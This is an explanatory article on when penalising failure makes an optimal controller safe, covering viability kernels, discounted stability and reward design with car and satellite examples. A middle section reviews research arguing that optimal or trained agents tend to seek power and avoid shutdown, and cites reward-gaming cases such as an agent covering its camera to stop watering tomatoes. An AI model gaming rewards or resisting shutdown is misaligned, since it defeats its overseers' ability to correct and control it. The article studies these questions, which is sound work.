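# When the Optimal Controller Is Safe: Failure Penalties, Viability and Safe Learning

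## The control problem, failure and the largest safe set

Optimal control is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with how best to steer a system over time, such as a car, a walking robot or a fishery. Reinforcement learning is a way to solve the same problem from data, by trying actions and recording what follows. In both fields, an engineer describes the task with a reward, a number for each step that is higher when things go well, and then looks for the rule for choosing actions that yields the most reward in the long run.

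Most tasks also include something that must never happen, such as a car hitting a wall or a robot falling over. Engineers often express this by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the system fails, then optimising as usual. They mostly choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when this method provably works, meaning that the controller with the highest penalised reward avoids failure and also does the task as well as safety allows. The example of a car driving at a wall can illustrate all the definitions needed.

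### States, actions and return

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that matters for what happens next. For a car heading straight at a wall, that means its distance from the wall and its speed. The *action* is whatever the controller can set. Suppose that the car starts at 20 m/s, and that once a second it either holds its speed or brakes at 5 m/s² for the whole second. The *dynamics*, written f, turn a state and an action into the next state:

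xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

From 20 m/s, holding speed for one second uses up 20 m of road, while braking for one second uses up 17.5 m and slows the car to 15 m/s. The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

A *controller* u, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a *policy*, gives an action for each state. The controller and the starting state x together fix the whole future, and the *discounted return* puts a single number on that future:

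G(x, u) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 per second, a reward ten seconds away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Massiani and colleagues often use a *discount time* τ, where γ = exp(−1/τ), so 0.9 per second gives a τ of about 9.5 s. A small τ makes the controller short-sighted.

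The *value function* V gives, for each state, the highest return that any controller can achieve from there. An *optimal controller* achieves it from every state. The value function satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(x) = max over actions a of [ r(x, a) + γV(f(x, a)) ]

In words, the best return from the current state is the reward for one action plus the discounted best return from the next state. Reinforcement-learning papers such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) call the quantity in brackets the Q function. In each state, an optimal controller takes an action that maximizes it. A crash several seconds away therefore affects the current choice only through the value of the next state.

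For example, consider a car that earns one point per metre covered and nothing more after a crash, which ends the run. At 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s, holding speed earns 20 now and leads to a state worth 29.0, for a total of 20 + 0.9 × 29.0 = 46.1. Braking earns 17.5 and leads to a state worth 30.5, for a total of about 45.0. The optimal controller therefore holds its speed for two steps, then covers the last 10 m and hits the wall in the third. Crashing is optimal here because the reward counts only metres, early metres count for more than later ones, and driving into the wall is the quickest way to cover all 50.

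### Why "do not step into failure" is too weak

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states where the distance is zero or less. An obvious fix is to keep the reward and forbid any action whose next state lies in the failure set.

At 50 m from the wall, the car holds its speed, which this rule permits because the car arrives at 30 m without failing. At 30 m it holds again and arrives at 10 m, which the rule also permits. At 10 m, even a second of full braking would take 17.5 m, so both actions hit the wall and the rule permits neither.

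The only decision that mattered was made two seconds earlier, at 50 m, where the rule allowed either action. Stopping from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so the car needs more than 40 m to stop short of the wall. At 30 m it has not crashed and its brakes work, but even under full braking it will hit the wall in 2 s, at 10 m/s.

*Inevitable Collision States*, a paper on robot motion planning, uses its title as the name for such states, from which the robot eventually collides whatever it does next. Thomas and colleagues call the same states "irrecoverable" and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time.

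*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) estimates how much of a realistic state space these states take up for a vehicle near an obstacle. The researchers sampled 12,000 combinations of position, heading, speed, slip and yaw rate. A geometric check marked 8.57% of them unsafe. A second check, which simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres over 1.5 s, marked 10.95% unsafe, so 2.60% of the states that looked clear could no longer be saved. That figure depends on how many manoeuvres are simulated. It was 6.53% with one manoeuvre and stopped changing after eighteen. I would not read 2.60% as a measure of danger, because a controller that earns reward by leaving little margin can visit those states far more often than a random sample does.

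### The viability kernel

To avoid failure, a controller must stay out of a set larger than the failure set. The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and states outside it are *unviable*. For the car, a state is viable when its distance from the wall in metres exceeds speed²/10, with speed in metres per second, so the boundary is a parabola on a plot of distance against speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same braking example to relate viability to inevitable collision states, which are exactly the states that have not failed but lie outside the kernel. The *time to failure* of an unviable state is the longest that any controller can delay failure. At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, it is 2 s.

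The concept comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed into a general theory of systems that must stay within limits. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) credits the field's first theorem, from 1942, to Nagumo and describes the kernel as the set of states with infinite exit time.

A set is viable if the system can stay inside it forever from each of its states. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, proves that the kernel is the largest viable set that avoids failure, and in this sense it is also the largest safe set. Any viable set that avoids failure lies inside the kernel by definition. The kernel is itself viable because, if a trajectory never fails, the rest of it from any later moment never fails either, so every state along it belongs to the kernel. A trajectory that leaves the kernel therefore cannot return to it.

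A step-by-step construction shows how far short the one-step rule falls. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, start with the set V₀ of states that are acceptable now. V₁ keeps the states in V₀ from which some action leads back into V₀, V₂ keeps those in V₁ from which some action leads back into V₁, and so on. For the car at 20 m/s, the distance required grows like this:

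| Set | Condition | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | has not crashed | more than 0 m |
| V₁ | can avoid a crash for 1 s | more than 17.5 m |
| V₂ | can avoid a crash for 2 s | more than 30 m |
| V₃ | can avoid a crash for 3 s | more than 37.5 m |
| V₄ | can avoid a crash for 4 s | more than 40 m |

V₅ equals V₄ because the car has stopped after four seconds of braking. Once two successive sets are equal, the construction has found the kernel. V₀ requires only that the car has not failed yet, which is the weakest condition in the sequence. Stopping the construction early leaves in states from which failure is unavoidable. A viable set found by other means contains no such states, though it may leave out some safe ones.

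The number of steps depends on the system. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues applied the method to hake and anchovy off Peru, where both stocks and both catches had to stay above set minimums. Under the conditions they assumed on growth rates, the construction finished at V₁. But computing the kernel is hard for general nonlinear systems, and designers often have to work without it.

### Two problems and one question

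A controller is *safe* if it never enters the failure set from any viable starting state. The definition covers only viable starting states because every controller fails from an unviable one. Safety in this sense depends only on the dynamics and the failure set, not on the reward.

To combine safety with reward, Massiani and colleagues measure failure on the same scale as the return. Their *discounted risk* is

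ρ(x, u) = the sum over t of γᵗ × (1 if xₜ is in the failure set, 0 otherwise)

In this setup, the system enters a harmless resting state immediately after failing, so a failure counts only once. The discounted risk ρ is γᵀ if the controller fails at step T, and 0 if it never fails. Since γᵀ is positive for every finite T, the discounted risk from a state is zero exactly when the controller is safe from that state.

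For the car at 50 m, braking at once gives ρ = 0, while holding speed puts it in the failure set at the third step and gives ρ = 0.9³ = 0.729. Holding speed makes the crash certain, and ρ is below 1 only because the crash is three steps away, so 0.729 is not the probability of a crash. From 30 m, the lowest achievable ρ is 0.9² = 0.81.

With these pieces, the two problems look like this:

| | Constrained problem | Penalised problem |
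|---|---|---|
| Maximise | G(x, u) | G(x, u) − pρ(x, u) |
| Over | safe controllers only | all controllers |
| Effect of a crash | rules the controller out | costs p, discounted to the time of the crash |
| Starting states | viable states | all states |

The constrained problem describes the engineer's goal but is hard to solve directly. The penalised problem is an ordinary reward problem with a penalty p for entering the failure set, so standard reinforcement-learning methods apply to it, and the designer only has to recognise failure when it happens. Other papers apply the penalty differently. For example, Thomas and colleagues impose a penalty C at every step after failure, forever, which adds up to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on entering the failure set.

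For a safe controller ρ is zero, so its penalised score equals its return, whatever the size of p. If an optimal controller of the penalised problem is safe, its return is therefore at least as high as that of every other safe controller, and it also solves the constrained problem. The remaining question is whether the optimal controller is safe.

Whether the car's optimal controller is safe depends on p. The best safe plan from 50 m is to brake for three seconds, hold 5 m/s for one second and then brake to a stop 5 m from the wall, for a return of 40.1. Driving straight into the wall returns 46.1 − 0.729p. This is 45.4 when p = 1, so the optimal controller crashes, and 31.5 when p = 20, so it stops. The two plans tie at about p = 8.2, where one optimal controller stops and another hits the wall.

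Because of such ties, Massiani and colleagues call a value function *safe* if all of its optimal controllers, not just one, are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. They mainly ask which penalties p make the value function of the penalised problem safe. This property concerns only the finished controller, so a learning algorithm may still drive the car into the wall many times before it finds a controller that never does.

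## Why study the optimal controller before the learning process

When people ask whether a learned controller is safe, they may mean the controller that the learning algorithm is heading towards or the controllers it tries along the way. The first can avoid failure even if some of the others don't, and the reverse is also possible.

A two-state example from Massiani and colleagues shows how the failure penalty determines whether the optimal controller is safe. The system starts in a safe state. Its controller can stay there for no reward, or leave, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and puts the system in the failure set one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, a penalty of p lowers the return by 0.1p, so leaving is worth 1 − 0.1p and staying is worth 0. These are equal at p = 10, so the optimal controller leaves and fails when the penalty is smaller and stays when it is larger.

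Suppose a learner starts without this information and has 100 runs, with one choice per run. A curious learner tries each action once and then repeats whichever scored better, while a timid learner always stays.

| | Curious learner | Timid learner |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5, optimal controller fails | 99 failures | 0 failures |
| p = 20, optimal controller is safe | 1 failure | 0 failures |

The timid learner never fails in either row, so a lack of failures during training is no evidence that the optimal controller is safe. The curious learner with p = 20 fails once, but only because it has to leave once to discover the penalty for leaving.

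### The case for starting with the optimum

The main reason to study the optimal controller first is that better learning brings the learner closer to it, whether or not it is safe. Suppose the curious learner keeps picking its action by coin toss in some share of its runs. Cutting that share from 20% to 2% lowers its failure rate from 10% to 1% when p = 20, but raises it from 90% to 99% when p = 5. If the optimum is unsafe, as it is when p = 5, an engineer who responds to crashes with more training will make them more frequent.

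Knowing that the optimum is safe also narrows down the causes of any remaining failure. Suppose every optimal controller for the car's penalised problem stops short of the wall, but the trained car hits it anyway. Then either training has not reached an optimal controller or the real car differs from the model, perhaps because its brakes are weaker. Without that analysis, the reward could also be at fault, and a crash caused by a badly chosen reward can look the same as one caused by poor training.

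The answer also applies across algorithms, because the set of optimal controllers depends on the dynamics, the reward, the discount factor, the failure set and the penalty, not on the search method. Every optimal controller for a safe value function is safe, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm returns.

Massiani and colleagues limit themselves to this question and do not focus on safe learning or approximation error. They contrast their work with methods that keep every intermediate controller safe. Those methods typically restrict exploration and often produce a safe controller with lower reward than the best safe one.

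### Near-optimal controllers

One objection to studying the optimal controller first is that nobody has the exact optimum of a large problem. A trained controller is at best close to it, and it can have nearly the optimal return without being nearly as safe. In the two-state example with p = 10.1, leaving is worth −0.01, so a controller that fails every time scores within 0.01 of the optimum. With p = 20, leaving scores 1 below the optimum, so a controller within 0.01 of the optimum can fail in at most 1% of runs.

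The approach largely withstands this objection, but the engineer now has to ask how much return an unsafe controller gives up. She can still study this before any training, since it is a question about the penalised problem. She can increase the loss with a larger penalty, although Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties may hamper exploration and numerical solution.

The viability kernel raises a similar difficulty, because a state counts as viable even if no learner would find the controller that avoids failure from it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a state with 10 to the power of ten billion actions, all but two of which lead to the same place. An optimal controller can choose among three outcomes there, but a learner that tries actions at random will only ever see one. If that outcome were a crash and the other two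 were safe, the state would be viable, but every realistic learner would still crash.

### Failures that nobody listed

An optimal controller is safe only with respect to the failure set that someone wrote down. The car's best safe plan from 50 m begins with three seconds of full braking. If another car is following closely, that plan may cause a collision from behind, but the failure set contains only the wall. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because p multiplies the discounted risk ρ, and ρ includes only failures in that set.

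Optimisation can also push a system towards harm that the reward leaves out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Learning the reward from data does not remove the problem, because a learned approximation might overlook side effects (*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*).

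Thorstad doubts that such examples tell us much about more capable systems, which may understand what people mean. He asked the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is some evidence that a model can supply restrictions its instructions omit. But the evidence comes from answers in a conversation, and a controller trained on a fixed reward may lack knowledge of such restrictions.

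The optimal controller is still worth studying when some failures are unlisted, though the analysis should not stop there. A learner that trains on the same reward and failure signal gets no information about the missing failures either. Working out the optimal plan in a small model can even reveal some of them, as it does here with the hard braking.

### The dispute over power-seeking

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have had a similar argument about what we can learn about trained controllers from optimal ones. It began with Turner and colleagues, who asked a different question from the engineer's: in a fixed environment, which actions are optimal for most reward functions?

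To make "most" precise, they consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. Suppose that a robot can reach any of ten resting states and remain there, and that in one of them it is switched off for good. If the ten states have different rewards and only the long-run average reward matters, the robot should go to the state with the highest reward. In nine-tenths of the possible assignments, the robot is still on in that state.

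They define the power of a state s as the ability to achieve a range of goals from it:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the optimal value of s under R, and E averages over reward functions. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

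Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetries in the environment, keeping more options open gives more power and is optimal for most reward functions. Controllers that are optimal for average reward also tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score. The researchers conjecture that optimal controllers with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

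They acknowledge that the theorems cover only optimal controllers in finite environments, that learned controllers are rarely optimal, and that designers don't pick rewards at random. Seeking power also isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3.

Turner's later essay "Reward is not the optimization target" questions whether reward describes what a trained system is trying to achieve at all. It argues that the conditions under which reward becomes the target are too narrow to apply to future reinforcement-learning systems. The writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, summarises the disagreement and asks for proofs or experiments that show when reward is the target.

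The two-state example suggests why the answer depends on the algorithm. The timid learner never leaves, so the point for leaving never affects it, and with p = 5 it stays safe even though the optimal controller fails. Standard proofs that a learning algorithm reaches the optimum assume that it keeps trying every action in every state, which a real car cannot do. But an algorithm with an accurate model of the system could search that model for the highest return and choose to leave without having tried it. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that training will produce the optimal controller. An unsafe optimum is still unacceptable, because a better search may find it.

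Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, though not necessarily the goal its designers intended. They then prove that, in a new situation where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the proof requires that pursuing the learned goal produce optimal behaviour in the states visited during training, but does not otherwise constrain that goal. The counting argument can therefore be applied again in states that training never reached.

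There is evidence that a learned goal can fit the training data and go wrong elsewhere. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. That agent was not avoiding shutdown, though. The theorem also still assumes that the agent optimises its learned goal, even though it relaxes the assumption about what that goal is.

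Thorstad makes three objections to the original theorems as an argument for catastrophic risk:

- Avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. An agent could want to keep its options open without wanting nearly enough power to do that.
- The result depends on how the model represents shutdown. In the robot example, replace the single "off" state with 91 harmless states that the robot can move between but never leave. Now 91 of the 100 resting states are forms of shutdown, and the same count favours shutting down. If a sensible agent would treat those 91 states as equivalent, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.
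- An agent acts on the reward function it has, and not on rearrangements of it. The fact that most rearrangements favour staying on says little about an agent whose actual rewards favour switching off.

These objections weaken the inference from the mathematics to real systems, not the mathematics itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the idea, using a more general decision-theoretic framework. It argues that such results are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power, but it does not defend the whole case for catastrophe.

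Unlike either side of this dispute, the engineer with a car and a wall knows the reward. She doesn't need to count reward functions, so Thorstad's objection about rearrangements does not apply to her. Turner's later argument still applies, because she can know that the optimal controller stops before the wall without knowing whether training will find that controller.

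## Checking whether the task reward keeps the controller safe

Before tuning a penalty, an engineer can check whether the task reward already keeps the system safe. With discounting, a reward for holding the system near a target can fail to do this even when the state is a single number, although a system that drifts away seems bound to score badly.

### An optimal controller that runs away

Suppose that a state x should stay at zero. Left alone it grows by 20% per step, and the controller can add any number u to it:

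xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ

The cost of each step is 0.01x² + u², which penalises effort more heavily than being off target. Minimising the discounted cost is the same as maximising a return whose rewards are the negative costs. Engineers call a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs a *linear-quadratic regulator*.

The lowest achievable discounted cost from x, written J(x), has the form Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation then becomes

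Px² = min over u of [ 0.01x² + u² + γP(1.2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2γPx/(1 + γP), so the next state is 1.2x/(1 + γP). Putting this u back into the Bellman equation leaves an equation for P alone, the discounted *Riccati equation*:

P = 0.01 + 1.44γP/(1 + γP)

At γ = 0.5, this simplifies to 0.5P² + 0.275P − 0.01 = 0, whose positive root is P ≈ 0.034. At γ = 0.95, it becomes 0.95P² − 0.3775P − 0.01 = 0, whose positive root is P ≈ 0.422.

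| γ | P | Optimal action | Factor per step | State after 10 steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.034 | −0.020x | 1.18 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.2x | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.422 | −0.344x | 0.86 | 0.21 |

At γ = 0.5, the optimal controller lets the state grow forever, although u = −1.2x would bring it to zero in one step. It does so because delaying a correction reduces its discounted penalty. One step of delay makes the state 1.2 times larger and the effort penalty for correcting it 1.44 times larger, but discounting halves the weight of that penalty, so it counts for only 0.72 times as much. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.37, so the controller acts immediately. This comparison explains the direction of the effect but not the exact boundary at γ = 0.8, because the controller can also correct the state partially.

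### When discounted control is stable

A controller *stabilises* the system if every trajectory that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman, who solved the linear-quadratic problem, warned that engineers often assume "tacitly and incorrectly" that optimal control implies stability (quoted in Granzotto, 2019, *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*).

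Without discounting, two conditions are enough for linear-quadratic problems: the controller must be able to steer the system, and the cost must reflect the state. To state the second condition precisely, write the state cost as the squared length of Cx, and let A be the matrix that moves the uncontrolled state forward. The pair (A, C) must be *observable*, meaning that the sequence of values Cx determines the whole state. In the example above, dropping the 0.01x² term breaks this condition. The optimal controller then does nothing, because that has zero cost, and x grows by 20% per step.

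Discounting weakens the guarantee. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017) explain in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* that multiplying the state and action at step t by γ^(t/2) turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one. The theory therefore guarantees only that the rescaled state shrinks, and the real state can still grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. This limit is 1.41 at γ = 0.5, which is above the 1.18 found earlier, and 1.026 at γ = 0.95. In continuous time, the corresponding limit on the growth rate is 1/(2τ), according to *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025).

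To see when the real state shrinks, rearrange the Bellman equation for the lowest cost J, where c is the cost that the optimal controller pays now:

J(next state) − J(x) = [ (1 − γ)J(x) − c ] / γ

If c always exceeds (1 − γ)J(x), the remaining cost J keeps falling, and under mild conditions so does the distance to the target. From x = 1 with γ = 0.5, c is 0.010 and (1 − γ)J(x) is 0.017, so J rises. With γ = 0.95, c is 0.128 and (1 − γ)J(x) is 0.021, so J falls.

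Gaitsgory and colleagues turn this into a test that doesn't require knowing the optimal action. The test is passed if J(x) is at most C times the lowest possible cost of one step from x, for some C below 1/(1 − γ). In the one-number example, this requires γ above 0.978, although the system is stable for any γ above 0.8. In their own two-state example, the test succeeded from γ = 0.846, a version that used the optimal controller's actual cost succeeded from about 0.334, and the system was stable from about 0.311. Passing such a test is enough to establish stability, but a system can fail it and still be stable.

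Raising γ does not always help, either. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a two-state system that is stable without control. The optimal controller keeps it stable for γ below 0.02, destabilises it for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, and keeps it stable again for γ above 0.12.

For a linear system with a known model, the simplest check is to compute the eigenvalues of the controlled system, which generalise the factors 1.18 and 0.86. Tests based on J matter more when an algorithm has learned J from data. These tests tend to be stricter than necessary, as *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) also finds for one such bound on γ.

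For nonlinear systems, the main result comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. They make two assumptions, which resemble the linear ones:

- *Controllability*: the controller can bring the system to the target at a cost bounded in terms of its initial distance, with the same bound for every γ.
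- *Detectability*: the state cannot stay far from the target while the running cost stays low.

They then prove that stability holds *semiglobally and practically* as γ approaches 1. This means that, for any large region of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal controller brings every trajectory from the region into the neighbourhood and keeps it there if γ is close enough to 1. They need stronger assumptions to guarantee that trajectories reach the target itself. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for random dynamics, namely that the system keeps returning to the neighbourhood.

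A chemical reactor simulated by Gaitsgory and colleagues shows what "practically" can mean. At γ = 0.999 it settled about 0.001 from the best operating point, while at 0.9 and 0.8 the gap was clearly visible. The reactor's cost is negative, which violates the assumptions of Postoyan and colleagues, but the reactor satisfies a related condition called strict dissipativity.

If the optimal controller is unstable, the obvious remedy is to discount less. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (2025) automates this by solving a sequence of problems with weaker and weaker discounting. When the task fixes γ, de Brusse and colleagues search for a stabilising controller whose discounted cost is close to the optimum. Their controllers lose little performance in their examples, but the loss depends on the system. In the one-number example at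 γ = 0.5, any rule of the form u = −kx that stops the growth has a discounted cost of at least 0.1x², about three times the optimum.

### Stable and safe are different properties

A stable controller can still be unsafe, because safety depends on every state the system passes through, not only on where it ends up. At γ = 0.95, the controller above takes the state from 5 through 4.28, 3.67 and 3.14 towards zero. If the states between 3 and 3.5 are failures, it fails on the third step, whereas u = −1.2x would have jumped over them.

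A safe controller can also be unstable. Suppose failure means |x| ≥ 10 and the failure penalty is large enough to make every optimal controller safe. At γ = 0.5, the optimal controller still lets the state grow from x = 1, because correcting it later reduces the discounted return less. It only has to intervene before the state reaches 10.

In some problems a safety limit does produce stability. Gaitsgory and colleagues consider a state that doubles at every step, with a cost of u² that doesn't depend on the state. Without a limit, the optimal controller does nothing and the state grows without bound. When they require the state to stay between −1 and 1, the optimal controller multiplies it by 1/(2γ) per step, which shrinks it for every γ above 0.5. The controller acts only because of the limit. But they imposed the limit as a hard constraint, and an engineer using penalties needs to know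 when the reward alone will have the same effect.

### The zeroth-order condition

Massiani and colleagues answer this by comparing values on the two sides of the boundary of the viability kernel. Write V_p for the value function of the penalised problem with penalty p, and V for the best return from a viable state using safe controllers only. In continuous time, the value function V_p is safe if

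highest V_p over unviable states < lowest V over viable states

They call this the *zeroth-order condition* because it compares the values themselves, not their slopes. If every unviable state is worth less than every viable one, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying in it. Strictly, "highest" and "lowest" are a supremum and an infimum, which the values may approach without reaching.

In discrete time, the reward for the step that leaves the kernel matters too:

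R_out + γ × (highest V_p over unviable states) < R_in + γ × (lowest V over viable states)

Here R_in is the lowest reward for any action that leads to a viable state, and R_out is the highest reward for any other action.

The earlier two-state example, where leaving earns 1 and γ = 0.1, shows why the reward terms are necessary. With p = 5, the failure state is worth −5 and the viable state is worth 0 under safe control. The continuous-time inequality therefore holds, but the optimal controller still leaves. The discrete-time condition is 1 − 0.1p < 0, or p > 10, which is the exact threshold for this example.

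### Why the condition works

The proof takes any controller that fails from a viable state and builds a safe one that scores higher. In the car example, the car now starts 70 m from the wall and stays at 20 m/s because its controller never brakes. After one second it is 50 m from the wall, which is still viable, but after two seconds it is 30 m away, which is not.

A new controller can copy the old one from 70 m to 50 m and then, at the last moment, switch to a safe backup controller that brakes. Such a backup always exists because the switch happens in a viable state. Both controllers earn the same 20 points in the first second, so any difference in their total reward must come later.

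In general, let T be the last step at which the unsafe controller is still in the kernel, and let S be the discounted return that both controllers collect before T. Then

unsafe controller ≤ S + γᵀ[ R_out + γ × (highest V_p over unviable states) ]

best safe controller ≥ S + γᵀ[ R_in + γ × (lowest V over viable states) ]

The zeroth-order condition makes the second right-hand side larger than the first, so the unsafe controller cannot be optimal. The same argument applies to every unsafe controller and every viable starting state, so all optimal controllers are safe and therefore also optimal for the constrained problem.

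A controller's action can depend only on the current state, so Massiani and colleagues define the spliced controller to copy the unsafe one in the states along the shared stretch and to follow the backup everywhere else. If the backup leads back onto the shared stretch, the system follows that stretch again as far as the splice and still stays in the kernel.

### Why it asks for more than safety needs

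The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It compares the best unviable option with the worst viable one, even if no controller ever has to choose between them. Suppose that the two-state example gains a third state, which the system can never leave and which costs 5 per step. That state is viable, since nothing there leads to failure, and it is worth −5/(1 − 0.1) ≈ −5.6. The condition now requires

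1 − 0.1p < −5 − 0.56

so p must exceed about 66. The choice in the original state hasn't changed, and any penalty above 10 still makes every optimal controller safe.

Massiani and colleagues note that the condition cannot handle smooth systems in continuous time. It needs a jump in value at the edge of the kernel, but under Lipschitz dynamics, where nearby states move at similar velocities, failure can take arbitrarily long from states just outside the edge. A penalty that far in the future has almost no weight. They leave open what should replace the condition. In practice, an engineer can approximate the model with one in which failure takes a bounded time, as Massiani and colleagues do in their main numerical experiment.

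Checking the condition exactly also requires the viability kernel and the values on both sides of it, which few engineers have. The condition is mainly useful for predicting how a change in the reward will affect safety, since anything that raises its left side or lowers its right side makes it harder to meet.

### Three rewards for one satellite

Massiani and colleagues tested these predictions on a simplified satellite. Its state is its distance x₁ from the planet and its radial speed x₂, positive when moving outwards. The controller sets a radial thrust u between −1 and 1:

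dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −10/x₁² + 0.01x₁ + u

In the second line, the first term is gravity and the second term is the outward effect of orbiting at a constant angular speed. They cancel at x₁ = 10, where the satellite can rest without thrust. The satellite fails if it crashes (x₁ ≤ 1) or leaves radio range (x₁ ≥ 15).

The kernel is much smaller than the region between those limits. Even full outward thrust cannot hold a resting satellite against gravity at a distance below about 3.1. A satellite at a distance of 10 cannot stop before it reaches 15 if it is moving outwards at a speed above about 3.1.

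They replaced the continuous states with a 401-by-301 grid and held each action for one second. They computed the value functions with γ = 0.6 by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Then they looked for the smallest whole-number penalty that worked for each reward.

| Reward per step | Penalty needed | Best unviable option | Worst viable option |
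|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at rest at distance 10, otherwise 0 | any above 0 | −0.0054 (at p = 1) | 0 |
| 1 at distances from 9 to 11 at any speed, otherwise 0 | 111 | −0.004 | 0 |
| −u², and a further −1 at speeds of 2 or more | 136 | −4.54 | −4.53 |

The last two columns give the left and right sides of the discrete-time condition.

The first reward is given only for reaching the goal. A satellite in an unviable state can never receive it, because the goal is in the viability kernel and no trajectory from there enters the kernel. In this model, every viable satellite can reach the goal, so even a penalty of zero would give safe optimal controllers. A positive penalty is still needed for the strict inequality. In other systems, it would also make optimal controllers avoid failure from viable states that cannot reach the goal.

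The second reward is simpler, but it also rewards a satellite that passes near distance 10 at an outward speed of 4 and is already certain to leave radio range. With p = 1, some unviable states have higher values than some viable states far from the band. The penalty has to be large partly because failure can be many steps away. At γ = 0.6, a penalty nine steps away is discounted to about 1% of its size, so at that distance a penalty of 111 counts about as much as one step's reward.

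The third reward is never positive for an unviable satellite, but it penalises viable satellites for avoiding failure. A fast satellite that has to brake at full thrust receives a penalty of 2 per second, and four or five seconds of this account for a value near −4.5. Failure ends the braking penalty, so failing looks better than braking unless the penalty for failure is larger than the penalty for the whole manoeuvre. The best behaviour is still to rest at distance 10, so an engineer who looks only at the peak of the value function would miss the problem.

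These penalties are specific to this satellite and to γ = 0.6. 136 is the smallest penalty at which every viable state has a higher value than every unviable one. Safety requires less than that, so a smaller penalty might already give a safe controller. The ordering of the three rewards is more informative than the exact numbers.

The gaps in the table are also narrow. With the first reward and p = 1, the best unviable option is only 0.0054 worse than the worst viable one, so a learned value function with an error of 0.01 might rank them in the wrong order. Even a well-designed reward therefore needs a larger penalty than the smallest one that works in theory.

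### Rules for designing the reward

Massiani and colleagues sort changes to the reward by their sign and by where they apply:

| Change | To viable states | To unviable states |
|---|---|---|
| Add a positive reward | does not raise the penalty needed, and may lower it | can raise it |
| Add a negative reward | can raise it | does not raise it, and may lower it |

The safest starting point is to reward only task success and leave everything else at zero. Engineers rarely use this reward alone, because a learner that tries actions at random may never receive it. They add intermediate rewards to guide the learner, and these usually cause the safety problems.

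**One fix is to reward progress only where the system can still avoid failure.** The original reward gave the car a point per metre even after it was too late to brake. Suppose the car now earns points for a second of driving only if it ends that second with enough room to brake, which means more than speed²/10 metres to the wall. From 50 m, holding speed leaves the car 30 m from the wall and earns nothing, while the best safe plan still earns 40.1 points. The optimal controller therefore stops without any penalty, whereas the original reward needed a penalty of about 8.2 from the same start. The ranking of safe plans doesn't change, because they always meet the new requirement.

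An engineer who doesn't know the exact kernel can use a cautious estimate, such as one that assumes weaker brakes. Any penalty above zero then still gives a safe controller, though it may drive more slowly than necessary. For the satellite, the same rule means giving reward near distance 10 only at low speed.

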